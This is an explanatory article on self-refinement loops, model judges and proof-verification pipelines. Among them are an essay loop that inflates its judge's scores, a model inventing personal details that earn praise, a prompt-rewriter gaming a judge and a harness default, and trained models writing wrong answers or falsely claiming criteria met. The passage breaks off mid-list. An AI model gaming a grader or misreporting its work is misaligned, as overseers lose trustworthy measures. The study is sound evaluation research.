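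### One model in two roles

The researchers started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model acted as judge and another as author. The judge wrote feedback and gave marks from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, plus an overall mark. The author read these and rewrote the essay. The two copies went through this cycle five times.

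The judge could see either one or three earlier rounds of the exchange, and so could the author, which makes four combinations. Running every essay through all four produced 92 chains per model, each with the original and five revisions. Three kinds of grader then marked the essays against the same rubric:

- **The inside judge** was the one in the loop. It saw the earlier drafts and marks, and the author acted on its feedback.
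- **The fresh judge** was the same model, but it saw one essay at a time with no history, and its marks never reached the author.
- **People** with a background in the humanities also saw one essay at a time. Three of them marked each essay, and nobody saw two versions from the same chain.

With GPT-3.5, the inside judge and the people gave the original essays similar marks. The inside judge's marks then rose and levelled off, while the human marks stalled and then fell at the last revision. The fresh judge's marks stayed close to the human ones. *Reward hacking* is when a system raises its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The term usually describes training, which changes a model's weights, but here the whole effect arose within a conversation and the weights stayed the same.

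People also saw steady improvement in grammar and punctuation. But on the other parts of the rubric, they saw gains stop after one revision or reverse in the last few.

The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its inside judge still gave higher marks than people did, especially in the middle rounds, but the human marks rose toward the end instead of falling. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

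### Two runs, draft by draft

Pan and colleagues print one full GPT-3.5 run, which starts from an essay about leading a school choral speaking team. The table shows the inside judge's marks. (The printed runs include a mark for originality as well.)

| Draft | Main change from the draft before | Style | Depth | Detail | Originality | Grammar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
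| 1 | Reworded throughout | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | Opening reworded, two sentences added on the lessons of leadership | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | None | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | Closing joke cut, two more sentences on leadership | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | One more sentence on leadership | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The judge had asked for more reflection on leadership, and from the second draft on, the author mostly responded by adding general statements to the end. The third draft is identical to the second but scored two points lower for detail, so a harness that kept the highest-scoring draft would choose partly by chance.

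One GPT-4 run started with an impersonal essay about happiness. The judge asked for personal examples, so the author invented some. It added a story about a hard semester during the writer's college years, which is odd in a college application, and later a friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. The judge praised the first story for its personal touch and raised the mark for depth from 7 to 9. The human graders couldn't have caught invented details like these, because they never saw the original essay. Their marks measure quality better than the inside judge's, but they don't measure whether an essay is still true of the person who wrote it.

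### What the fresh judge rules out

Both judges were GPT-3.5, marking the same texts against the same rubric, but only the inside judge was given the earlier exchange. The fresh judge did not overrate the revisions, so the inside judge's inflated marks came from the loop and its context, not from model grading in general.

The four history settings support this. When the judge and author saw the same number of earlier rounds, the inside marks and human marks clearly diverged, and the gap was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays per setting, it may still have existed.

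It is less clear why a shared history should matter. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge are vulnerable to the same shortcuts because they are the same model, so the drafts move towards text that both overrate. But the fresh judge was also the same model, and it didn't overrate the drafts. A judge that saw three earlier rounds showed no significant inflation when the author saw only one, so the judge's memory doesn't fully explain the inflation either. The experiment never used different models as author and judge, so it can't show whether using the same model matters.

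Later work confirms that old marks can distort new ones, though not always upwards. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models mark 20 fixed texts out of 5, with and without a note about an earlier mark. The note said that the text was a revision and had received a low mark before, which the researchers had in fact picked at random. It lowered the average mark of seven models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of its marks that reached the pass level of 4 fell by 22 percentage points. A harness that shows the judge a draft's earlier failing mark may therefore reject a good revision. The study used only low earlier marks, so it doesn't show whether high ones would inflate the next mark, as the history in Pan's loop may have done.

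### A score the loop is built to raise

A product's internal quality score is poor evidence of quality because the product's revision loop optimises for it. A rise from 6 to 9 over five rounds could mean that the essay improved, that the writing model adapted its drafts to what the judge scores highly, or that the judge's scoring shifted during the conversation. If the harness stops once a draft scores 9, every finished essay will have a 9, whatever its quality.

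No published study seems to have used newer models to repeat the comparison of inside judge, fresh judge and people. The closest is *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette, 2025), which tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as editors. The models preferred to add and elaborate, whereas human editors often deleted and simplified. The models were also poor at telling good edits from bad ones, and small errors built up over repeated revisions until the text drifted from what its author meant. Both printed runs from 2024 fit that description. The study didn't track the scores of a judge inside the loop, so it can't show whether such a judge would have detected the drift.

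More direct evidence comes from loops that revise a model's instructions instead of an essay. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops on contract review and code assessment, with models released in 2026. One model rewrote the instructions for a reviewing agent, and another judged whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that used certain stock terms, and the first model exploited this by instructing the agent to begin every explanation with a preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses didn't change.

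In another case, the score improved because of a flaw in the harness. The task was to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the rewriting model replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the harness recorded a default of 3 for everything. These defaults happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the harness selected the placeholder as the best version.

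Wahi's account is one engineer's field report, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases and mostly no comparison group. The loops also kept only the best-scoring versions, so they selected more strongly for versions that exploit the judge's weaknesses than Pan's loop did, which continued from every revision. Still, the examples show that a 2026 model can find a judge's preferences without being told what they are.

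Training can push a model to satisfy its evaluator even more strongly than revision does. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from its own evaluations of its answers. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator would approve. Supplying the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have met the marking criteria when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. The judge could still give these answers high scores. A five-round revision loop doesn't train the model, so these results show what can go wrong but not how often it would in a product.

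### How fair is a fresh model judge?

An evaluator who distrusts the internal score can give the finished work to a fresh model. In Pan's experiment, that judge agreed well with people, but newer studies suggest that such judges can correctly identify the better version and still misjudge how much better it is.

In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 rewrite decompiled code to make it more readable. Such code is reconstructed from compiled software and is hard to read because the original names are gone. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated both versions without knowing which was which, and one person rated 20 of the same pairs.

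| Overall usefulness (1 to 5) | Before rewriting | After rewriting | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The model and the person agreed well on ranking (the correlation was 0.77), but the gap in the model's ratings was 2.8 times larger. Most of the difference comes from the model's low rating of the raw code, so it isn't mainly due to one Claude model overrating another's work. The person was a volunteer with no experience of reverse engineering and may have been too generous to the raw code. Asjad concludes only that at least one of the two ratings of it is wrong. Checking only whether the model and the person preferred the same version would have missed their disagreement about the size of the gap.

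A common worry is that models favour their own work. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. For each measure, all three judges marked the same 200 outputs, including 40 from each of the three models. After allowing for real differences in quality, they found no significant self-scoring bias. However, agreement among the judges reached the usual threshold for acceptable reliability on only one of five measures, so the test could have missed a modest bias.

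*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) did find a bias in an older model, OpenAI's o1. The model and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on students' programming answers, and then o1 and three people marked the feedback. The human markers didn't know which feedback came from o1. Compared with them, o1 gave its own feedback higher marks and the assistants' feedback lower ones. The human markers also rated o1 above seven of the nine assistants, so here too the model was right that its work was generally better but exaggerated the gap.

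These two results may be compatible. Dalerci and colleagues compared a judge's own outputs with those of other models, while Chen and colleagues compared them with human writing. A judge could rate its own text and another model's equally and still prefer machine-written text to a person's. If so, using a judge from a different company wouldn't remove the bias.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on getting web content cited in AI-generated answers, warns that circularity is most dangerous when one model produces the rewrite, the response and the score. Its first recommendation is to use a judge from a different model family. It also recommends checking a sample of the judge's scores against people's and keeping at least one measure that needs no judge. Both of these would help even if all model judges had the same preferences.

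### Does a second model add any evidence?

A harness can also present a call to another model as a tool. For example, the drafting model might call a tool named "risk expert", which passes the question to a second model and returns the reply in the same format as a database result. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that this disguises the second model's opinion as an observation.

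Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a step strengthens the justification for a claim only if it adds a new observation or an independently validated rule of inference. They sort tools into three types by this standard. A database query or a sensor reading observes the world. Sorting or filtering the results is a computation, which preserves their connection to the world. A language model generates further claims, and a better model generates better claims but still no observations. If a harness treats every tool result as an observation and lets it influence whether a claim is accepted, generated claims end up supporting other generated claims. The two authors present this as a theorem, although they come close to assuming the conclusion. They propose labelling each tool by type and never counting a model's reply as an observation.

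A second look can still catch mistakes. In the rail refund example, the critique added no observation, because the policy passage was already in the input, but it noticed the voucher error and turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pan's loop did improve the essays' grammar. Asjad reports that outside reviews of near-final drafts of the code study caught two errors that rerunning the analysis would have reproduced. One was a chance-performance baseline built from the wrong set of names.

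Romanchuk and Bondar can accept all of this, because their argument concerns justification, and they make no claims about model quality or task performance. The real disagreement is over whether a judge's track record can justify relying on its verdict. Suppose that 70% of drafts are right, and that a judge passes 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The share of passed drafts that are right is then

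(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 85%

The verdict can be informative even though the judge has observed nothing new, as long as the judge passes correct drafts more often than wrong ones. If 70% of drafts are correct and the judge passes 95% of both the correct and the wrong ones, the share of correct drafts among those it passes is still 70%, so the verdict adds no information. Someone has to measure both pass rates against known answers to find out whether the verdict is informative, and that measurement comes from outside the loop.

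The test of a judge also has to match how the harness uses it. GPT-3.5 would have looked like a reasonable grader if tested on single essays, because its marks were close to people's when it graded without earlier rounds of history. It was much less reliable after several rounds of shared history, so pass rates measured on first drafts may not hold for fifth drafts.

Wahi's own system keeps a model as reviewer because no fixed rule can determine whether a proposed instruction is generally useful or merely fits a test case. The system rejects any change that fails a fixed check, even if the reviewer approves it, and keeps the rest only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall. Over about 50 rounds, the checks and measurements blocked or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

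## An olympiad mathematics pipeline built from ordinary models

An expert can usually establish whether each step of a proof follows, which leaves less room for disagreement than judging whether an essay has improved. Researchers can therefore compare a model's verdict on its own proof with an expert assessment that rests on more than taste.

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) put three commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5) through the same loop of drafting, checking and correcting, without further training. With each model, the loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Huang and Yang report that the same models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively in an earlier test, where each model made 32 attempts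 at each problem and picked its own best.

### Six steps and five clean checks

IMO contestants have to prove their answers. The pipeline writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical English, with web search, code and all other tools switched off. The same model does all the work:

1. It drafts a solution. The prompt puts rigour above everything else and tells the model to present partial results if it can't finish, and not to guess.
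2. It reviews the draft and tries to improve it.
3. Acting as the verifier, it goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report.
4. It rereads the bug report and deletes any complaint that was itself a mistake. This step is optional.
5. It corrects the solution, or rewrites a passage that the verifier misunderstood, and the new version goes back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes verification five times out of five, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

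Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens for thinking per request, and Huang and Yang saw it use almost all of them on the first draft. Step 2 is a second request, so it gives the model up to 32,768 more. Some of the improvement that seems to come from self-criticism therefore comes from the extra thinking.

The verifier's prompt forbids it to repair anything. It must classify faults as critical errors, which break the argument, or justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but its proof is incomplete. After a critical error, it skips whatever depends on that error and checks the rest. After a gap, it assumes the doubtful claim is true and continues checking. One bug report can therefore list several unrelated faults, which gives the model more information than a verdict of "wrong".

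The pipeline uses no outside signal, so it is a form of intrinsic self-correction, which had a poor record on mathematics in 2023. It does far more checking than the early self-correction loops did, and it can stop without producing a proof. Huang and Yang run the whole procedure repeatedly, hoping that each run ends in either a correct proof or a report of failure.

### Where 85.7% comes from

Huang and Yang give the pipeline's accuracy as about 85.7%, but five out of six problems is 83.3%. Counting points gives the same result, because each IMO problem is worth 7 points and five perfect solutions earn 35 out of 42. A score of 85.7% would be 36 points, which would require one point for Problem 6. Huang and Yang describe Problem 6 as a failure for all three models and mention no partial credit, so the figure may be a slip. Thirty-five points was enough for a gold medal, and Liu (2026) reports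 in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own systems also scored 35 that summer.

The baseline figures do count points. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that tests models on new contests as soon as the problems come out. For each IMO problem, a model wrote 32 proofs and then judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament. Two human experts independently graded the winning proof. The scores are averages over four repetitions of the whole process.

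| Model | Best of 32, as Huang and Yang quote it | Best of 32, in Balunovic and colleagues | Cost of one run through the six problems | With the pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 13.3 of 42 points | $108 | 5 of 6 solved |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | 5.0 of 42 points | $132 | 5 of 6 solved |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 16.0 of 42 points | $54 | 5 of 6 solved |

The Grok 4 figures are inconsistent, since 5 points is 11.9% and 21.4% would be 9 points. The source of the higher figure is unclear.

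The best-of-32 baseline is already a pipeline, since the model judges its own proofs in a tournament to select one. One of the human judges looked through some of the unselected proofs and estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without the tournament. Huang and Yang could have compared their pipeline with a baseline that had no such selection, which would have been much easier to beat.

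The results on Problem 2 are the best evidence that the loop does something that sampling doesn't. GPT-5 and Gemini averaged 0.0 points on it and Grok 4 averaged 0.3, although each wrote 128 proofs over the four repetitions. The pipeline solved it with all three models. Gemini needed a hint to use analytic geometry in the first experiments, but later solved the problem without one.

The MathArena team independently tested the pipeline by running the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code came out. Huang and Yang report that the pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on the MathArena platform, says that the team's expert graders wrote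 a marking scheme for each of the ten problems and marked the solutions by hand. This is better evidence than the IMO result because the people who built the pipeline neither ran the test nor marked it. But the test covers only one model and ten problems, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the design of the loop and how much from the extra computation.

### What a fair comparison would need

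GPT-5's gain over the best of 32 can't be attributed to the pipeline alone, because several other things changed at the same time, though Huang and Yang write that the gain "isolates the contribution of our pipeline".

The pipeline uses far more computation than a single draft would, but it's unclear how it compares with 32 drafts and a tournament, because the paper's main text gives neither the total computation nor the number of runs. Huang and Yang do say that solving Problems 1 and 2 without hints took more computation than solving them with hints.

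The stopping rule differs too. In the baseline, each repetition submitted one proof per problem, so an unlucky attempt lowered the average. The pipeline could run again until it accepted a proof. If one run had a 20% chance of solving a problem, ten independent runs would solve it at least once 89% of the time. That might be useful to a mathematician who can pay for repeated runs, but the baseline figures measure the average success of single attempts.

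The marking also differed. Independent judges scored the baseline proofs, while Huang and Yang offer the pipeline's complete proofs as their main evidence, for readers to check.

A baseline matched for token use would give the pipeline and at least two rivals the same budget per problem, fixed in advance and covering every token, including those spent on abandoned runs. Both rivals would use the pipeline's model and its prompt for rigour, and both would write independent drafts. One would choose among its drafts by tournament. The other would put each draft through the pipeline's five checks without revising any of them. If the second rival did as well as the pipeline, the benefit would come from filtering, and the bug reports would add nothing. Judges would mark every proof without knowing which system wrote it, and the experimenters would repeat the test several times because six problems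 are very few. Huang and Yang report no such baseline, and nobody can work one out from the published results without knowing how many tokens the pipeline used.

### A coding loop with published costs

Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, do publish their costs. They tested a manager-and-worker loop on 100 hard programming problems. One call to the model acts as manager, writing a plan and assigning one task at a time to other calls, which act as workers. Each worker starts with an empty context, reads a shared set of notes and the current program, does its task and updates both. The loop can run for up to ten rounds, and every call goes to the same model. If a problem has public example tests that the harness can run, the harness runs them on each new program, and a failed test overrides the manager's decision that the job is finished.

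| Model | One call | With the loop | Cost per 100 problems, one call | Cost per 100 problems, loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | $2.73 | $5.76 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | $18.95 | $47.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | $3.46 | $15.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | $3.41 | $11.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | $0.41 | $1.50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | not run | $61.11 | not run |

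The scores are averages over five passes through all 100 problems, so every failure counts. A buyer can learn a lot from this table. Luna with the loop does about as well as Terra without it, for less than half the price. Flash-Next with the loop does at least as well as Fable 5 without it, for under a tenth of the price. (Its lead of 2.6 points isn't statistically significant.)

The table doesn't show that the loop is the best way to spend more money on a given model. Gao and colleagues say they didn't attempt a comparison at equal token counts. For Flash-Next, the loop costs 2.1 times as much as one call, so an obvious alternative is to make two independent calls, run both programs on the public tests and submit one that passes. This might do well, because the single call in the experiment couldn't use the tests, which the harness could run for 73 of the 100 problems. Gao and colleagues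 also cite a 2026 paper by Tran and Kiela in which single agents beat multi-agent systems at equal thinking budgets on questions that require combining several facts.

Part of Flash-Next's gain comes from the loop avoiding empty answers. Of the model's 500 single calls, 20 produced no code, compared with none of its runs with the loop. Without those 20, the single call scores 87.7%, and the loop's advantage shrinks from 8.8 points to 5.3. Running the tests can't explain all of the loop's benefit, because an earlier version that didn't run them raised Claude Opus 5 from 88% to 95% in a single pass. That version left Kimi K3 at 86%, and it made Qwen3.6-35B worse when that model's reasoning was off.

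The benchmark's grader was an unreliable verifier. When a program used one common command to read its input line by line, the grader kept returning the first line, so correct programs failed. Four problems also had answer keys that accepted only one of several valid answers. Correcting both faults raised Terra's score with the loop from 72.6% to 88.0%, and its single-call score from 69.8% to 80.8%. The loop's apparent benefit therefore grew from 2.8 to 7.2 points, although the programs were the same. Fable 5 never used that command, so the first fault did not lower its score.

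### How much five checks are worth

Huang and Yang judge from long experience that their verifier seldom misses a critical error, and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss. They didn't measure how often it is wrong. The claim about extra runs assumes that the checks are at least partly independent, and repeated checking is much less useful if they aren't.

In an invented example, a pipeline produces 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 100 are right, and accepts those that pass all five of its checks. A right proof passes each check 95% of the time, and a flawed proof 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, a right proof passes all five 77% of the time, and a flawed proof only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). The pipeline then accepts about 77 right proofs and 2 flawed ones, so 97% of what it accepts is right.

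Now suppose that one in ten of the flawed proofs contains an error that the verifier never detects, perhaps because the proof relies on a false theorem that the model treats as true. Those 90 proofs pass every check. The pipeline accepts them along with the 77 correct proofs and 2 other flawed ones, so only 46% of the accepted proofs are correct.

| Checks a proof must pass | Right proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted, independent checks | Share of accepted proofs that are right | Flawed proofs accepted, with a blind spot | Share of accepted proofs that are right |
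| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95 | 270 | 26% | 333 | 22% |
| 2 | 90 | 81 | 53% | 163 | 36% |
| 3 | 86 | 24 | 78% | 112 | 43% |
| 5 | 77 | 2 | 97% | 92 | 46% |
| 10 | 60 | 0 | almost 100% | 90 | 40% |

With a blind spot, going from five checks to ten makes the accepted proofs less reliable, because the extra checks discard some correct proofs but none of the 90 flawed proofs the checker cannot catch. An evaluator who tested only single checks would hardly notice the blind spot, since flawed proofs would pass 37% of the time instead of 30%.

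The difficulty of the problem also matters. If only one candidate in 100 is correct, five independent checks with the same verifier leave 76% of accepted proofs correct. If the model can't solve the problem, every accepted proof is wrong, so running the pipeline until it accepts something is dangerous. The chance of at least one acceptance is 52% after 300 flawed candidates if the checks are independent, and 66% after only ten with the blind spot.

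The verifier's blind spots probably matter more when the model revises a proof than when it writes independent drafts. Each bug report leads the model to remove errors the verifier can detect, so the flawed proofs that survive several rounds are more likely to contain errors it can't detect. The essay loop similarly drifted towards whatever its own judge overrated.

Problem 6 could have been a small test of this. The pipeline's solution with Gemini relied on a false claim about where a tile can lie on the board. When Huang and Yang discuss the failure, they don't say whether the verifier rejected that solution, as the pipeline's designers hoped it would, or passed it five times, which would mean it repeatedly missed the error.

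### Errors that repeated checks miss

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, gathered 21 expert-judged proofs of research-level statements. An ordinary check of the whole proof caught eight of the ten invalid ones. The other two relied on false mathematics that looked rigorous, in areas the model didn't know well. Sun then made the model write out every step in more detail and account for each fact it used. This stricter check rejected all ten invalid proofs but failed to verify three of the valid ones, because the model didn't know conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one case, it wouldn't assume that a group was linear, as specialists in that field do. Ten invalid proofs are too few to estimate a rate, but the two misses are the kind of error that the invented example assumes.

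Liu describes a more extreme case. Three mathematicians, including Liu, had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 55 years. They put an early draft through twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and no round found an error. OSVerify, a tool running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one that affected three places in the proof. If the rounds had been independent, each with only a 30% chance of catching the error, all twelve would have missed it just 1.4% of the time. Liu worked on these tools and chose the case because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that even models from two companies can repeatedly miss the same error.

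OSVerify uses one call to propose possible errors in a proof and another to decide whether each one is real. Liu reports tests of it with deliberately weak models, measuring the share of flawed proofs that a method rejects while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. On a set of research-level proofs, OSVerify rejected 58.0% of the flawed proofs, compared with 35.9% for a vote among 16 ordinary checks. It also beat voting when both had the same token budget, at every budget the researchers tried, although this comparison covers only the verifier. The results suggest that checking in a different way can help more than repeating the same check.

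The choice of model matters too. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, *Beyond Benchmarks* compares scores from three model graders with the scores after human review.

| Whose proofs | Human review | GPT-5.4 as grader | Claude Opus 4.6 as grader | Gemini 3.1 Pro as grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
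| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

GPT-5.4's grades were almost the same as the humans', while Gemini graded both of the weaker models too generously. Gemini overrated Claude's proofs even more than its own, so this looks like leniency rather than favouritism. Huang and Yang call their pipeline "model-agnostic", meaning that it works with any model, but replacing the model also replaces the verifier and so changes the verifier's error rate.

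### From olympiad problems to research

By spring 2026, models could solve most olympiad problems without such a pipeline. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA olympiad. On the 2025 olympiad, the best model released before the contest had scored just under 5%. Pipelines are now used on research problems, which have no marking scheme and may have no solution.

In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 18 research projects from seven experts or groups of experts, who knew of no solution to any of them. QED solved five without human guidance, for roughly $50 to $1,000 each. The experts confirmed that the proofs were correct and original, and judged three of the five comparable to papers in established specialist journals.

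In QED, the verifier receives the problem and the finished proof but not the reasoning behind it. It first compares the statement proved with the original problem, word by word, because models sometimes prove an easier version. It then looks up every cited theorem at its source, and checks each step in detail only if both of these checks pass. For harder problems, a separate call plans the proof, and another decides after each failure whether to fix the proof, change the plan or start again. The citation check gives QED an outside signal that the olympiad pipeline lacked, and targets one of the most likely blind spots, a theorem that the model cites as true but nobody has proved.

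When GPT-5.5 was the verifier, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts accepted all 17. This is much better evidence than Huang and Yang's impressions of their verifier, but finding no mistakes in 17 proofs is compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to about 16%, even if the proofs were independent. They probably weren't, since QED solved only five projects and used a different model as verifier for one of them. Outside probability theory, the experts also assessed each problem at most once, so most of the 17 proofs may concern a few questions in probability.

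An and colleagues report that incorrect proofs were accepted more often in their earliest attempts, when the same model wrote and checked the proofs in separate calls. Several of the successful runs also used one model for everything, so having a different model check the proofs wasn't necessary. The improvement may have come from the structured checks or from a newer model.

To compare QED with a model alone, An and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro two of the probability problems QED had solved, five times each. None of the ten attempts produced a complete proof. QED spent about $1,000 on one of those problems and $200 on the other, so the comparison isn't matched for cost. QED's simpler mode, which lacks the separate planning call, provides a more informative comparison. It also failed on both problems after repeated attempts. It kept changing strategy and never wrote more than ten pages, whereas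 the successful proofs ran to 20 and 15 pages. They present this as a diagnosis of two cases, not a measured success rate.

### What the rejected attempts would show

The count of 17 accepted proofs is more informative because An and colleagues also report the totals of 214 candidates and 18 projects. If they had published only the five solved projects, a reader couldn't tell whether QED solves nearly every problem or very few. A mathematician deciding whether to use it needs to know how often it produces anything, as well as how often its accepted proofs are right.

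The cost of a success also depends on the cost of the failures. The five solved projects cost about $1,950 in total, or $390 each. If the 13 unsolved projects cost the same on average, total spending was about $1,400 per solved project. An and colleagues give no costs for the failures and describe only some of them, partly because mathematicians are still working on the problems.

Published successes also don't show how many correct proofs a verifier rejects. A verifier could have a perfect record among accepted proofs by rejecting all but the most obvious ones. In the invented example, the pipeline discards 23 of its 100 correct proofs. QED's verifier rejected 197 candidates, and without experts' verdicts on those, nobody knows how many were correct.

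Selective reporting also distorts the comparison between a pipeline and the model alone. If a tester asks a model once and it fails, the failure counts. A pipeline discards its failed drafts during a run, and its failed runs may go unpublished. Huang and Yang report the problem they couldn't solve, but not how many runs they needed to solve the other five. Gao and colleagues fixed their 100 problems in advance and scored every pass, so selective reporting doesn't affect their percentages.

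In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Liu groups them into 372 families of results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. If every family is correct, the success rate is about 9%, which readers couldn't have calculated from the manuscripts alone. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

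Liu also reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, which the company's own review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. All eleven were false acceptances by the strict standard of Huang and Yang's verifier, but perhaps none were if all that matters is whether the theorem is true. Anyone who reports a verifier's error rate therefore has to say how they counted proofs that were wrong as written but repairable.

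## The same coding model run in different harnesses

SWE-bench Pro uses automated tests to check whether an AI agent can fix or extend real software. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on it in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues quote both figures in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, from a leaderboard run by Morph, a vendor of coding tools. In the standard harness, the six leading models all scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Changing the harness therefore changed Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points, about twice the 4.9-point gap between first and sixth place.

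This comparison uses two published results, and nobody held everything else constant. Claude Code also comes from the company that trained the model, which may matter. In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 138 long tasks and found that proprietary models did best in their makers' own harnesses, which they call a "home-field advantage". Grok 4 shows a similar gap on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. It scored 58.6% in the open-source harness SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in the harness of its developer, xAI. A standard harness may suit some models better than others, even though it is the same for all of them.

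Published examples like these probably overstate the usual effect, since people rarely write up a harness that makes no difference. Controlled experiments measure the effect better. Code suits these experiments because running the program usually shows whether the agent succeeded, so fewer results depend on a judge's opinion than with essays or proofs.

### What a harness decides during a run

The harness determines which tools a coding model can call and how they are described to it. Offering more tools can make an agent perform worse. Zhang and colleagues cite the web company Vercel, where one agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after the company cut its tools from 15 to two.

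The harness also builds the model's context. A run can last 50 steps, and each adds commands, file contents and error messages. One harness may keep all of it in order, so an important message from step 3 ends up far back in a very long input. Another may summarise the older steps and search them for relevant passages, which risks dropping a detail that matters later.

Harnesses also differ in how they handle errors during a run, such as a command that times out or a tool call that the software can't read. The customer-service test τ-bench comes with four harnesses. One ends the attempt after a malformed tool call, while another lets the model continue, so the same mistake by the same model can fail the task or only use up a turn. Some harnesses check the work before submitting it, for example by rejecting an empty answer. The harness also sets when a run ends, so an agent that needs 41 turns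 fails if the limit is 40.

In an extreme case, the harness did so much that the choice of model made no difference. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits clean data. The original harness handled retries, paging, duplicates and submission. On one task, seven models from Llama-3.3-70B to Claude Fable 5 submitted byte-identical files. On the published leaderboard, a script with no language model scored 96.8, compared with 97.5 for two leading models.

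The researchers then left all of those jobs to the model. Four of the seven models still submitted perfect data, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other two scored zero. The new harness showed differences between the models that the old one had not, but it also required the model to write out every record again in its submission. The researchers attribute Llama's zero to that clerical task and not to poor decisions about the data.

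### Nine scores from three models and three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the choice among similarly capable models. In an experiment published in May 2026, they tested this by running GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in every harness they tested on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination of model and harness on all 100 problems twice, with the same limits of 50 steps per problem and two minutes per step.

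The three harnesses formed a ladder:

- **Minimal:** keeps the full history in order, describes every tool at length, passes on raw error messages, never retries a failed tool and accepts an empty answer.
- **Improved:** limits the context to about 32,000 tokens by summarising older steps and retrieving the relevant ones, offers only the tools that fit the task, and tries a failed tool up to three times.
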